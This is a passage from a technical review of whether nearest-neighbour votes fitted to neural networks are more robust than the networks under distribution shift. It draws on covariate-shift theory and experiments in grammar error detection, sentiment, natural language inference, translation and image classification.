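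### Confident votes on distant inputs

The vote can remain just as certain far from the stored examples, because the weights depend only on the differences between distances. This is why adding 100 to every distance in the earlier worked example left the vote unchanged.

Real distances rarely grow by exactly the same amount, but for remote inputs the effect is nearly the same. Consider a vector at distance $\rho$ from the origin in the direction of a unit vector $u$. When $\rho$ is large, its distance to the stored vector $r_k$ is approximately $\rho - u \cdot r_k$. The large number $\rho$ is common to all the distances and cancels, so the weights approach

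$$w_k \to \frac{\exp(u \cdot r_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u \cdot r_j/\tau)}$$

These limits depend on the input's direction but not on its distance from the stored examples. In the invented detector, an input with the vector $(0, 100)$ is 97 units from the nearest stored example and resembles nothing in the training data, yet its vote is 1.49, the same as for an exact copy of a stored error.

The size of the vote does have a limit. Since $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and every label is $-1$ or $+1$, each neighbour contributes a value between $-(1 + |\gamma|)$ and $1 + |\gamma|$ before weighting. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so their weighted average is in the same range, and

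$$\beta - (1 + |\gamma|) < f_{\text{KNN}}(x) < \beta + (1 + |\gamma|)$$

With $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the vote always lies between $-1.5$ and $1.5$. The network's score has no such limit and would be 100 for the remote input above. That score converts to an error probability of practically 1, and the vote converts to 0.82. The vote is more moderate, but it would be equally moderate for a copy of a training example, so it doesn't distinguish the remote input from a familiar one. Limiting the vote's size also doesn't change its sign, which determines the prediction. Only the raw distance can show that the input is unfamiliar, and the weights discard it.

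### Guarantees for nearest neighbours under covariate shift

Theoretical results for nearest neighbours are more encouraging. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, proved that under certain conditions the plain k-nearest-neighbour rule approaches the lowest possible error on the target distribution as the number of source examples grows, even without labelled target data.

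Their result requires stable labels, $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$, as in any covariate shift. The probability of a label must also change gradually from one input to a nearby one. Finally, the source has to overlap sufficiently with the target. Let $B(x, t)$ be the set of all inputs within distance $t$ of $x$, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the source and target probabilities of such a set. For practically every target input $x$ and every distance $t$, the overlap condition is

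$$P(B(x, t)) \ge C\, Q(B(x, t)) \left(\frac{t}{\Delta}\right)^{\kappa}$$

where $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between any two inputs and $C$ is a positive constant no larger than 1. The number $\kappa$, which Kpotufe and Martinet call the transfer exponent and write as $\gamma$, measures how quickly source data thin out around target inputs. If the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ has an upper limit, $\kappa$ is 0. If some of the target lies where there are no source data, $\kappa$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears.

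In a simple version of the result, the label probability changes at most in proportion to distance and there are no labelled target examples. With $n$ source examples, the rule's expected error then exceeds the lowest possible error by at most the order of

$$n^{-1/(2 + d + \kappa)}$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the region that target inputs occupy. Halving this bound takes $2^{2 + d + \kappa}$ times as many source examples. For $d = 2$, that is 16 times as many if $\kappa = 0$ and 64 times if $\kappa = 2$.

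No other method can guarantee a better rate under the same conditions, even if it knows both input distributions exactly. Transfer can also work in only one direction. If the source fills a cube and the target is a flat slice through it, $\kappa$ is 1, but if the two are swapped, $\kappa$ is infinite. This suggests that a broad training set could work well for a narrower target, even if transfer in the other direction fails.

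Kpotufe and Martinet's analysis does not directly support replacing a network with a vote, because their rule counts true labels and uses more neighbours as $n$ grows, while a vote approximation uses a fixed number of neighbours and relies heavily on the network's own scores. More importantly, a vote approximation measures distance in the learned representation, so the conditions have to hold there, and they can fail there even when they hold for the raw inputs.

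Take stable labels first. Let $\phi$ be the function that maps an input $x$ to its representation $z$. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that the probability of a label given $z$ is an average over all the inputs that share that representation:

$$q(y \mid z) = \frac{\int_{\phi(x) = z} p(y \mid x)\, q(x)\, dx}{\int_{\phi(x) = z} q(x)\, dx}$$

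The source version has $p(x)$ in place of $q(x)$. Even if $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, the two averages can differ because inputs that share a representation occur in different proportions in the source and target.

Suppose now that 5% of the training tokens and 95% of the target tokens in the invented detector example break the link between rarity and error. All four combinations of features occur in both distributions, the overlap is good enough for $\kappa = 0$, and the rules of grammar are the same. A nearest-neighbour rule that uses both rarity and the grammatical feature gets every token right once it has stored enough examples of each combination. But if the grammatical feature is hard to compute, training might produce a representation that keeps only rarity. Among rare words, 95% are errors in the source and 5% in the target. A vote based on rarity is then 95% accurate on the source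 and 5% on the target.

Johansson and colleagues give an example in which the representation also hides a lack of overlap. Each input has two features between $-1$ and $1$, and the label is 1 if the second feature is positive. The two features have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target, so no target input lies in a region with source data. If the representation keeps only the first feature, its values have the same distribution in the source and the target, and the overlap looks perfect. The rule "predict 1 if the first feature is negative" is right on every source input and wrong on every target input. In this representation, every target input has very close source neighbours, and nearly all of them have the wrong label for it.

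A representation can also weaken the overlap condition, although a bounded ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ stays bounded under any representation. Suppose the inputs are numbers between $-1$ and $1$, spread evenly in the target, while the source density falls towards zero as $|x|^{\kappa}$ near the middle. A representation that replaces the absolute value of each number with its square root, keeping the sign, stretches the region where source examples are scarce. The transfer exponent doubles from $\kappa$ to $2\kappa$, so the guarantee becomes weaker even though the representation loses no information.

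### What the impossibility results imply

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three common assumptions: labels are stable given the input, the source and target inputs have similar distributions, and a single classifier of the chosen type does well on both. It proves that if labels are stable but only one of the other two assumptions holds, no algorithm that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data is guaranteed to succeed.

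One example consists of evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains every second point, all with label 0, and the target contains the points in between, all with label 1. Labels are trivially stable because no point belongs to both distributions. If the points are closely spaced, any threshold on the line splits the two distributions in almost the same proportions. Yet the threshold classifier that does best on the source mislabels nearly the whole target.

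A nearest-neighbour rule does no better. It misclassifies every target point because the closest stored examples all have label 0. Kpotufe and Martinet's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it requires label probabilities to change gradually, and here they jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring points. Overlap between the source and target wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. Ben-David and colleagues note that the source could give each missing point a very small probability without changing the outcome, since a training sample would almost never include one.

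If the other two assumptions both hold, a guarantee is possible. Johansson and colleagues take an earlier bound of this kind and apply it to classifiers that use a fixed representation:

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \delta + \lambda$$

Here $\delta$ measures how differently the source and target inputs are distributed in the representation, as far as those classifiers can detect. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one of those classifiers can achieve. Training can reduce the first two terms while increasing $\lambda$, and the increase can go unnoticed because measuring $\lambda$ requires target labels. When the representation keeps only the first feature in their example, the source error and $\delta$ are both 0 but $\lambda$ is 1, so the bound does not rule out the classifier getting every target input wrong.

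These results mean that no choice of weights can give the vote a guarantee under those weak assumptions if all its labelled examples come from the source. The same is true of the original network, so the results are no reason to prefer either one. They also concern the worst case. Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice. Their theorems no longer apply once some target labels are available.

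Unlabelled target data can help too, but not reliably. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data. Weighting the source examples to resemble the target greatly improves the result on one task but badly damages it on the other. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper to collect.

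### When a vote could still help

A vote can be more accurate than its network if the network's mistakes are scattered. Suppose the network's decision boundary is so erratic that it gives the wrong answer at a random 20% of points, even though the true label is the same throughout the neighbourhood. If the mistakes are independent, a simple majority of the network's predictions at nine nearby points is wrong only about 2% of the time. The majority and the network disagree on about 21% of inputs ($D$), and the majority is right in about 93% of those cases ($a$), so its accuracy is higher by $D(2a - 1)$, or about 18 percentage points.

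The vote is likely to do much worse than this under distribution shift, because the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. A network that relies on how rare a word is makes the same mistake on one rare word after another. Averaging over neighbours removes scattered errors but not systematic ones like these.

The stored labels could also help where the network gets its own training examples wrong, by moving the vote towards the correct answer, although a confident stored score can outweigh the label stored with it. Schmaltz's results on held-out exam sentences are mildly encouraging, since the votes scored slightly better than the two detectors trained on sentence labels. But those sentences come from the source distribution, where the nearest stored examples are more likely to be relevant. We would need labelled news text to tell whether the vote is still right there in more than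 half of the cases where it disagrees with the network.

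## Accuracy of votes and networks on shifted data

In Schmaltz's grammar experiment, all 2,000 news sentences are labelled "correct". The vote raises fewer false alarms on them than the network does, so it is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. But the difference is small, and the choice of decision threshold could explain much of it.

### The grammar experiment

The original test set has about 2,700 sentences (41,477 tokens) from learners' essays. Schmaltz scored each detector and its vote on this set, then on the same set plus the news sentences, which add 51,120 tokens. The support set contained only the training essays both times. The votes used the eight nearest tokens, weighted by distance.

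The score is $F_{0.5}$. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged tokens that are real errors, and recall, $R$, is the share of real errors that the detector flags:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

On the essays, the detector trained on token labels has a precision of 75.00% and a recall of 31.40%, for a combined score of 58.70 out of 100. The score gives more weight to precision because users of a grammar checker probably mind a false alarm more than a missed error.

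| Detector's training | Predictor | Essays | Essays and news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token labels | Network | 58.70 | 40.35 | −18.35 |
| Token labels | Vote | 57.71 | 40.99 | −16.72 |
| Sentence labels | Network | 44.98 | 23.76 | −21.22 |
| Sentence labels | Vote | 47.04 | 26.26 | −20.78 |
| Sentence labels, min-max loss | Network | 46.62 | 25.76 | −20.86 |
| Sentence labels, min-max loss | Vote | 48.14 | 26.98 | −21.16 |

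Adding the news lowers every score by 17 to 21 points but changes the gap between the vote and the network by less than two points. For the two detectors trained on sentence labels, the vote's lead on the essays alone was about as large as its lead with the news included. The results therefore show very little effective robustness. Schmaltz claims only that the vote predicts at least as well as the network.

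How far the score falls depends on how much news the test set contains. Correct sentences can't change recall, but every false alarm in them lowers precision. The network trained on token labels flags about 1.9% of the correct tokens in the essays. If it had flagged the same share of the news tokens, its score would still have dropped from 58.7 to about 48. So roughly 11 of the 18 points lost come from adding correct words, and the rest from the network doing worse on news.

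The false-alarm rates are therefore more informative than the combined score. They follow approximately from the published precision, recall and token counts.

| Detector's training | Network, essays | Vote, essays | Network, news | Vote, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token labels | 1.9% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Sentence labels | 7.2% | 6.1% | 11.2% | 9.2% |
| Sentence labels, min-max loss | 4.3% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% |

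Both predictors do worse on news than on the essays, with false-alarm rates at least one and a half times as high. The vote's false-alarm rate on news is lower than the network's by about 0.2, 2.0 and 1.4 percentage points. Every news token is correct, so the vote's accuracy on news is higher by the same amounts.

But the news sentences contain no tokens labelled as errors, so whenever two predictors disagree about a token, the one that doesn't flag it is correct. The min-max vote also flags fewer tokens than its network on the essays (about 2,580 against 3,340) and finds fewer of the real errors there (25.4% against 29.1%), so a general tendency to flag less could explain its result on news. That can't explain the result for the detector trained on token labels, because its vote flags more tokens than the network on the essays and fewer on news. However, that vote avoids only about 130 false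 alarms in 51,120 tokens. The test also can't show whether either predictor would still find real mistakes in news text.

### Threshold and number of neighbours

Schmaltz reports no repeated training runs or confidence intervals for these scores, so it is unclear how much they would change with another random starting point or news sample. The threshold and the number of neighbours are easier to check.

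Schmaltz chose eight neighbours by comparing votes with a detector's predictions, not with the true labels, so the choice didn't directly favour accurate votes. Using several neighbours matters. With only the nearest token, the three votes score 53.05, 43.13 and 44.23 on the essays, each below its network's score. This fits the idea that averaging removes some scattered errors.

The threshold probably affects the score more than the choice between the vote and the network does. For the detector trained on token labels, Schmaltz gives two scores for what is apparently the same vote on essays and news, 40.99 and 42.5, probably because the first uses a threshold tuned on token labels and the second uses a threshold of zero. The other two votes never had a tuned threshold, and each one's two scores match apart from rounding. If this explanation is right, moving the threshold changed the score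 by 1.5 points, more than twice the vote's lead of 0.64 over the network.

The network trained on sentence labels also benefits from a better threshold. When Schmaltz tuned the threshold on 1,000 essay sentences with token labels, the network's score on the essays rose from 44.98 to 47.36, slightly above the vote's 47.04. However, the vote reached its score without any token labels.

For the min-max version, it is possible to compare network and vote at several thresholds. Schmaltz sorted the flagged tokens by the size of their scores and reported the precision of the top quarter, half and three quarters. Counting all other tokens as correct has the same effect as raising the threshold, and leads to these approximate $F_{0.5}$ scores on essays and news:

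| Flags kept | Network: number | Network: $F_{0.5}$ | Vote: number | Vote: $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,327 | 25.8 | 5,837 | 27.0 |
| Top three quarters | 5,493 | 27.3 | 4,377 | 29.1 |
| Top half | 3,662 | 29.3 | 2,918 | 31.5 |
| Top quarter | 1,831 | 29.0 | 1,459 | 30.5 |

At its usual threshold, the vote flags 5,837 tokens and scores 27.0. The network scores 27.3 when a higher threshold cuts its flags to 5,493. The vote's reported lead therefore disappears once the network flags about as few tokens. With stricter thresholds, the best score in the table is 31.5 for the vote and 29.3 for the network, so the vote may rank its flags slightly better. But finding those thresholds requires test-set labels, and a two-point gain would recover only a small part of the drop in score caused by the news data.

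### Sentiment in tweets and rewritten reviews

Schmaltz and Rasooly compared networks and votes on three tasks, using 25 neighbours and the original training data as support sets. The sentiment network was trained on 3,400 film reviews to tell positive from negative. Its shifted test set contains 4,750 tweets, half positive and half negative. The protein task has two test sets, TS115 and CASP12, neither of which is meant to be shifted.

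| Task | Test data | Measure | Network | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | TS115 | accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Protein structure | CASP12 | accuracy | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Sentiment | film reviews | accuracy | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | tweets | accuracy | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Grammar | held-out essays | $F_{0.5}$ | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Grammar | essays and news | $F_{0.5}$ | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Both sentiment predictors lose about 15 points on tweets. The vote leads by one point, or about 48 tweets, but the published figures are rounded, so the true difference could be anything from almost none to about 95 tweets. The vote also gains a point on CASP12, so a difference of this size can occur without a distribution shift. As with the earlier experiment, there are no repeated runs or intervals for these scores.

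The vote gets 86% of the negative tweets right but only 72% of the positive ones, compared with 94% and 91% for film reviews. A different threshold might therefore help on tweets as well, although choosing it would require labelled tweets.

The grammar result isn't an independent replication, because Schmaltz and Rasooly reused the 2021 test set and the same kind of detector. Their vote scored 0.43, close to the 42.5 Schmaltz had already found with a threshold of zero. The vote predicts whichever class has the higher score, and the lack of a separately tuned threshold may explain at least part of its lead.

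A second vote approximates the first by averaging the first vote's outputs over a separate set of source examples, weighted by distance. It has only one parameter to fit, and it scores 0.78 on tweets and 0.42 on essays and news. Accuracy on shifted data therefore hardly changes when the stored examples are replaced with others from the source distribution.

A smaller experiment by Schmaltz tests a much subtler shift. Crowd workers had rewritten film reviews with as few changes as possible to reverse their sentiment. The task is to pick out the words in a positive review that the rewriting changes, such as "amazed" where the negative version has "annoyed". The network learned only from labels for whole reviews, and the support set held 1,700 original reviews. The vote has a higher $F_{0.5}$ than the network on both the original reviews (29.5 against 26.2) and the rewritten ones (23.5 against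 22.5).

Here Schmaltz tuned both thresholds on words from original reviews, so a tuned vote can beat a tuned network. But the vote's lead shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.0 on the rewritten reviews, though it should have grown if the vote were more robust than the network.

### Networks trained to predict by vote

One paper seems to contradict these results. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, claim "robustness to out-of-domain data" for networks that predict by a weighted vote. These networks replace the usual final step, which turns class scores into probabilities, with an average over all the training labels:

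$$P(y = c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \exp(-\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2)}{\sum_{i} \exp(-\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2)}$$

Here $h$ and $h_i$ are the network's vectors for the new input and for training example $i$. The vote is part of the network from the start. In each small training batch, the network predicts every example from the labels of the others, and training adjusts the vectors to improve these predictions. This keeps the training data and nearly all of the architecture the same but produces new weights. Even a clear gain in accuracy would therefore be little evidence about a vote fitted to an already trained network.

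Card and colleagues found no such gain. They compared their classifier with ordinary networks of the same size on nine datasets of tables, images and text, averaging over five training runs. The test data came from the same source as the training data. The ordinary networks had higher average accuracy on all nine datasets, by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points on eight of them and by 1.4 on Covertype, which involves predicting forest type from map data.

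The claim about robustness concerns detection. One experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, for training and handwritten digits for testing. Neither classifier can be accurate on a digit, because every available label is a kind of clothing. The experiment measured whether a credibility score would be low.

To calculate an input's credibility, the method first adds up the weights of the training examples with each label, without dividing by the total weight. For each label, it then finds the share of held-out source examples whose sum for their own true label is no larger than the input's sum. The credibility is the highest of these shares. An input far from all the training examples has tiny sums for every label, so its credibility is near zero.

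In some cases, Card and colleagues' classifier gives unfamiliar examples lower credibility than an ordinary network does. When they left one of Covertype's seven classes out of training, examples from that class had an average credibility of 0.2 with their classifier and 0.9 with the ordinary network. On the digits, both models gave low credibility, though their classifier's was closer to zero. The two models gave similar credibility when they were trained on photographs of ten kinds of object and tested on a broader collection of small images.

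The comparison changes both the classifier and the basis for its credibility, because the ordinary network's credibility is based on predicted probabilities, which carry no direct information about distance. Card and colleagues say that their own classifier's probabilities also stay fairly high on out-of-domain inputs. The improvement therefore seems to depend on using the undivided sums, because dividing by the total removes the information about distance.

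### Falling back on neighbours

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, make a claim about the accuracy of a system that leaves the network's trained weights unchanged. Their task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the network's highest class probability is above a threshold $\tau$, the system keeps the network's prediction. Otherwise, it uses a distance-weighted vote over the nearest training examples. This vote counts only the true labels, not the network's stored scores, and isn't fitted to match the network.

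The paper reports that this combination outperforms BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model, and makes them more robust to adversarial inputs. These inputs are sentence pairs designed to make such models fail, not small changes that an attacker computes for a particular network.

The possible gain is limited, since only the uncertain predictions can change. If the network is unsure about a share $u$ of the inputs, and the network and the vote are right on shares $n$ and $v$ of those, then

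$$A_{\text{combined}} - A_{\text{net}} = u\,(v - n)$$

With $u = 0.20$, $n = 0.50$ and $v = 0.60$, the gain is two percentage points. Confident mistakes remain, which is a serious limitation when the network relies on a spurious feature.

The tests also don't hold the data completely fixed. One test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates so that shortcuts such as counting shared words often give the wrong answer. Rajani and colleagues trained on another dataset, ANLI, and set aside 10,000 of the HANS pairs for validation. They say they chose the threshold, temperature and number of neighbours on validation data, so the settings for HANS appear to depend on labels from the target distribution. A fair comparison would let the network use those labels too, for instance to adjust how readily it predicts that one sentence follows from the other.

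ANLI's test set is difficult because people wrote its examples to fool a strong model. But the training examples come from the same process, so the test set is not clearly shifted for a network trained on ANLI.

Rajani and colleagues suggest that neighbours can be more robust to some spurious correlations because they allow a more detailed boundary between classes. In one of their own examples, however, the neighbours are no more robust than BERT. In the first sentence, a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumps into the air, and in the second, his feet are not touching the ground. The second sentence follows from the first, but BERT predicted a contradiction. The four nearest training examples all mention colours and are all labelled "contradiction", so a vote over them makes the same mistake.

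Retraining BERT without the 10% of training examples that were most often retrieved as neighbours lowered its performance by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when the same number were removed at random. These figures are averages over three runs on a training set of only 1,666 examples. The result suggests that the network and the vote depend on many of the same examples, which is another reason to expect them to share mistakes.

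### Neighbour and linear classifiers on the same features

The final layer of most networks is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Comparing a network with a vote over its last representation is therefore close to comparing a linear classifier with a neighbour classifier on the same frozen features. In Schmaltz and Rasooly's protein model, the final layer is linear in the same vector that the vote uses to measure distance, and the network and the vote are within a point of each other in accuracy on both test sets. The grammar detector is a less direct comparison, because its scores also depend on the other tokens in the sentence. None of these votes is a pure neighbour classifier, because their sums include the network's stored scores.

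The two kinds of classifier can agree on source data and still disagree under shift. Suppose that a single feature separates two classes, with values spread around 0 for class A and around 10 for class B, both with a standard deviation of 1. The nearest-neighbour boundary is then near 5, halfway between the classes. A linear classifier could put its boundary almost anywhere in the gap between the classes, say at 6. Practically no source input falls between 5 and 6, so the two classifiers nearly always agree on source data, but they would disagree on shifted inputs that fall in that range.

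If class B shifts to an average of 7 with a standard deviation of 2, about 15% of its inputs fall between 5 and 6, where the neighbour classifier is right and the linear one is wrong. If class A instead shifts to an average of 3 with the same standard deviation, about 9% of its inputs fall in that range, and there the linear classifier is right. We can't tell from the source data which shift will occur, so those data are no basis for preferring either boundary.

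Schmaltz wrote or co-wrote every paper above that compares a finished network with a vote fitted to it. Under shift, these papers cover only two kinds of task, grammar and sentiment, both in English. The models are also old. BERT dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019, and Card and colleagues used image networks much smaller than current ones. These results can't establish whether votes over the features of newer models behave the same way. A model pretrained on far more text might represent news and essays more similarly, but that would probably help its own final layer as well as the vote.

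A stronger test would be to train the same detector several times, fit a vote to each version and set both thresholds on essays alone. The test would also need news text with real errors, so that a predictor couldn't do well just by flagging less. Adding labelled news to the support set changes Schmaltz's scores by far more than any difference between vote and network described here, but it also gives the vote new data.

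## Replacing or adding stored examples

A vote approximation can take in new data without retraining. The frozen network encodes each new labelled example for the support set, and the vote's fitted parameters ($\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$) stay the same.

Storing the right example doesn't always correct a mistake. The invented detector flags a rare word in a news report, with a vote of 1.45, because the nearest stored examples are all errors. Suppose we store another rare word that a journalist used correctly, with the label $-1$ and the same vector as the first word, so the distance is 0. The network also misclassifies this new example as an error, with a score of 2. The new example gets 88% of the weight, but its contribution before weighting is $\tanh(2) - 0.5 = 0.46$, which is still positive. The vote falls to 0.58, so the prediction is still "error". With $\gamma = 1.5$ instead of 0.5,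 the vote would be $-0.18$ and the prediction would be right.

So new labels correct the vote only if $\gamma$ is large enough, or if the network already scores most of the nearby new examples correctly. The second condition plausibly holds for news text, because Schmaltz's detectors wrongly flag only about 4% to 11% of its tokens. Most stored news tokens therefore have a negative score as well as the label "correct".

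Schmaltz also tests a simpler decision rule, which keeps a network flag only if the nearest stored token has both a positive score and an error label. A single stored token labelled "correct" can therefore cancel a flag, whatever that token's score, but the rule cannot add flags that the network missed.

### Adding news to the grammar detector

Schmaltz added 50,000 news sentences to the 28,700 essay sentences in the support set. The added sentences come from the same collection as the 2,000 news sentences in the test, but none is in the test. The table gives the distance-weighted vote's results on essays and news together.

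| Detector's training | Support set | Precision | Recall | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token labels | Essays | 43.98 | 32.23 | 40.99 |
| Token labels | Essays and news | 65.39 | 29.58 | 52.64 |
| Sentence labels | Essays | 24.65 | 35.54 | 26.26 |
| Sentence labels | Essays and news | 43.64 | 30.91 | 40.32 |
| Sentence labels, min-max loss | Essays | 27.41 | 25.38 | 26.98 |
| Sentence labels, min-max loss | Essays and news | 64.48 | 21.71 | 46.26 |

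These gains of 12 to 19 points recover between two thirds and nine tenths of what each vote lost when the news sentences were added to the test. They come entirely from higher precision. For the detector trained on token labels, the figures imply that false alarms fall from about 2,590 to 990, while the number of real errors found falls by about 170. All the real errors are in the essays, so the detector finds fewer errors in the source data. Some misused words in essays now have correctly used news words among their neighbours.

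A higher threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would help much less. The min-max vote flags about 2,120 tokens after the update and scores 46.3. Keeping only the strongest half or quarter of the original vote's flags gives a score of about 31 in both cases.

However, every added sentence is labelled "correct", and so is every news sentence in the test. A vote that merely recognised news text and never flagged anything in it would recover all of its lost performance, as long as its behaviour on essays stayed the same. The updated vote may partly work this way, in which case it would also miss a real misprint in a news report.

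### Storing the news or training on it

Schmaltz also trained two networks on the essays and the same news sentences, both without token labels.

| Detector's training | Network trained on essays | Network trained on essays and news | Vote with news stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels | 23.76 | 28.56 | 40.32 |
| Sentence labels, min-max loss | 25.76 | 33.25 | 46.26 |

Training on the news sentences helped much less than storing them. Schmaltz says this is presumably because of class imbalance. About 68% of the essay sentences in the test set contain an error. If the training essays are similar, adding 50,000 correct news sentences lowers the share of training sentences with errors from about 68% to about 25%, which could make a network less likely to flag errors.

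That fits the min-max network, whose recall fell from 29.1% to 11.7%. It fits the other network less well, because that network's recall rose from 36.7% to 40.1%. Its score on the essays alone fell from 44.98 to 39.57, which implies that its false-alarm rate there rose from about 7% to 11%, while its rate on news fell from about 11% to 6%. This network may instead have learned to tell learners' writing from journalism. Every faulty sentence in training came from an essay, so any sign of a learner's style would predict an error.

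These are also fairly weak baselines. Schmaltz doesn't report training the detector on the news with token labels, which would also have marked most words in the essays as correct. Nor does the paper report giving the news sentences less weight or storing only some of them. Storing the news worked better than simply mixing it into the training data, but a more careful training method might work as well.

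In Schmaltz's experiment on rewritten film reviews, which used the decision rule instead of the vote, storing new data worked less well than training on it. The network trained on 3,400 original reviews had an $F_{0.5}$ of 11.2 on the rewritten ones. The rule raised this to 15.8 with 1,700 original reviews stored, and to 18.3 when 1,700 rewritten reviews replaced them. A network trained on the same number of reviews, but of both kinds, scored 22.0 without the rule.

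With the essays alone, the grammar vote led the network by less than three points, so most of its new advantage comes from the 50,000 labelled examples of the target distribution. Adapting with labelled target data is useful, but this gain is not evidence that voting is a more robust way to use the original data.

### Language models and translation

The best evidence for this distinction comes from machine translation, where researchers have tried both old and new data in the same system. The method began with language models, which predict the next word of a text. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) ran a trained language model over a collection of text and stored each word with the network's vector for the text before it. They call these stored pairs a datastore, which serves as the support set.

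To predict the next word, the system finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one. The probability $p_{\text{kNN}}$ of a word $y$ is proportional to the sum of $\exp(-d_k)$ over the neighbours that were followed by $y$. The system then mixes this with the language model's own probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

Unlike Schmaltz's vote, this one counts only the true next words, and it supplements the network instead of imitating it. The mixture limits the damage from useless neighbours, because no word gets less than $1 - \lambda$ times the network's original probability.

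Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability of the correct word. Lower is better, and a model that always split its probability evenly between 20 words, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on a collection of books. Adding a datastore of other books reduced it to 20.47, while a model trained on books reached 11.89. On a logarithmic scale, the datastore closed about half of the gap. The best $\lambda$ was 0.65, compared with 0.25 on text like the training data, so the neighbours had much more weight in the new domain.

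Within one domain, storing text can lower perplexity more than training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59. Adding a datastore of about three billion tokens reduced this to 13.73, lower than the 15.17 of a model trained on all three billion.

In *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a German-English system built for news and tested it on five other kinds of text. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

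| Datastore | News | Medical | Law | IT | Koran | Subtitles | Average without news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.59 | 39.91 | 45.71 | 37.98 | 16.30 | 29.21 | 33.82 |
| News from the training data | 39.08 | 40.22 | 46.74 | 40.27 | 17.99 | 29.23 | 34.89 |
| Same domain as the test | 39.08 | 54.35 | 61.78 | 45.82 | 19.45 | 31.73 | 42.63 |
| All six domains | 38.88 | 54.54 | 61.11 | 48.63 | 19.22 | 31.70 | 43.04 |

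Giving the system a datastore of its own training data raised scores on the shifted domains by 1.1 points on average. Using data from the right domain instead raised them by 8.8 points, so nearly nine tenths of that gain came from the new data. The datastore of training data added more on news, 1.5 points, so it made the system slightly better everywhere but no more robust to the change of domain.

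The new translations provided both the datastore's contents and the validation data on which Khandelwal and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ and a temperature. For the domain datastores, they chose separate values for each domain. Schmaltz's update needed no such tuning.

A datastore's benefit seems to depend on more than its size. The subtitles datastore was the largest of the five, with 159 million entries, but produced the smallest gain, while the legal datastore produced the largest gain with 18 million. Mixing all the domains together did little harm, presumably because the search still found the relevant examples. The main practical drawback is that searching a datastore with billions of entries made translation about a hundred times slower.

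Later work has tried to reduce that overhead. *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2023) reports that translating a sentence involves only a few of the stored sentences, so it first finds similar sentences and builds a tiny datastore from them. This also filters out much irrelevant material. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still recommends domain-specific datastores for handling varied terminology and style without further training.

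### Visual memories

Researchers in computer vision call a similar collection of stored images a visual memory. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) used DINOv2, a network trained without labels, with frozen weights. They stored vectors and labels for the ImageNet training images and classified new images by a weighted vote. They then added images of 64 classes that don't occur in ImageNet to the memory. Adding these classes to an ordinary classifier would have required at least a new final layer. The vote classified about 87% of test images from the new classes correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

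They also tested the vote under distribution shift. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because they fooled an earlier classifier, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs that should resemble those in the original ImageNet. The linear classifier in the table uses the same frozen network and was trained on ImageNet labels. Its results come from the paper that introduced DINOv2.

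| Classifier | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 71.3 | 74.4 | 59.3 | 78.0 |
| Vote, ImageNet stored | 58.8 | 62.8 | 61.5 | 75.6 |
| Vote, larger collection stored | 61.1 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 77.6 |

With only ImageNet in memory, the nearest-neighbour vote is worse than the linear classifier on three of the four shifted sets, all except the drawings. On two of those three, it is worse by about 12 points. On ordinary ImageNet images, it is only about three points behind, at 83.5% against 86.3%. The form of the classifier can therefore matter a lot under shift even when the features are the same.

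A larger memory improves all four results, most of all on stylised pictures. But its labels came from running a much stronger classifier, with 22 billion parameters, on a huge collection of images. The vote therefore drew on both new images and some of what that classifier had learned.

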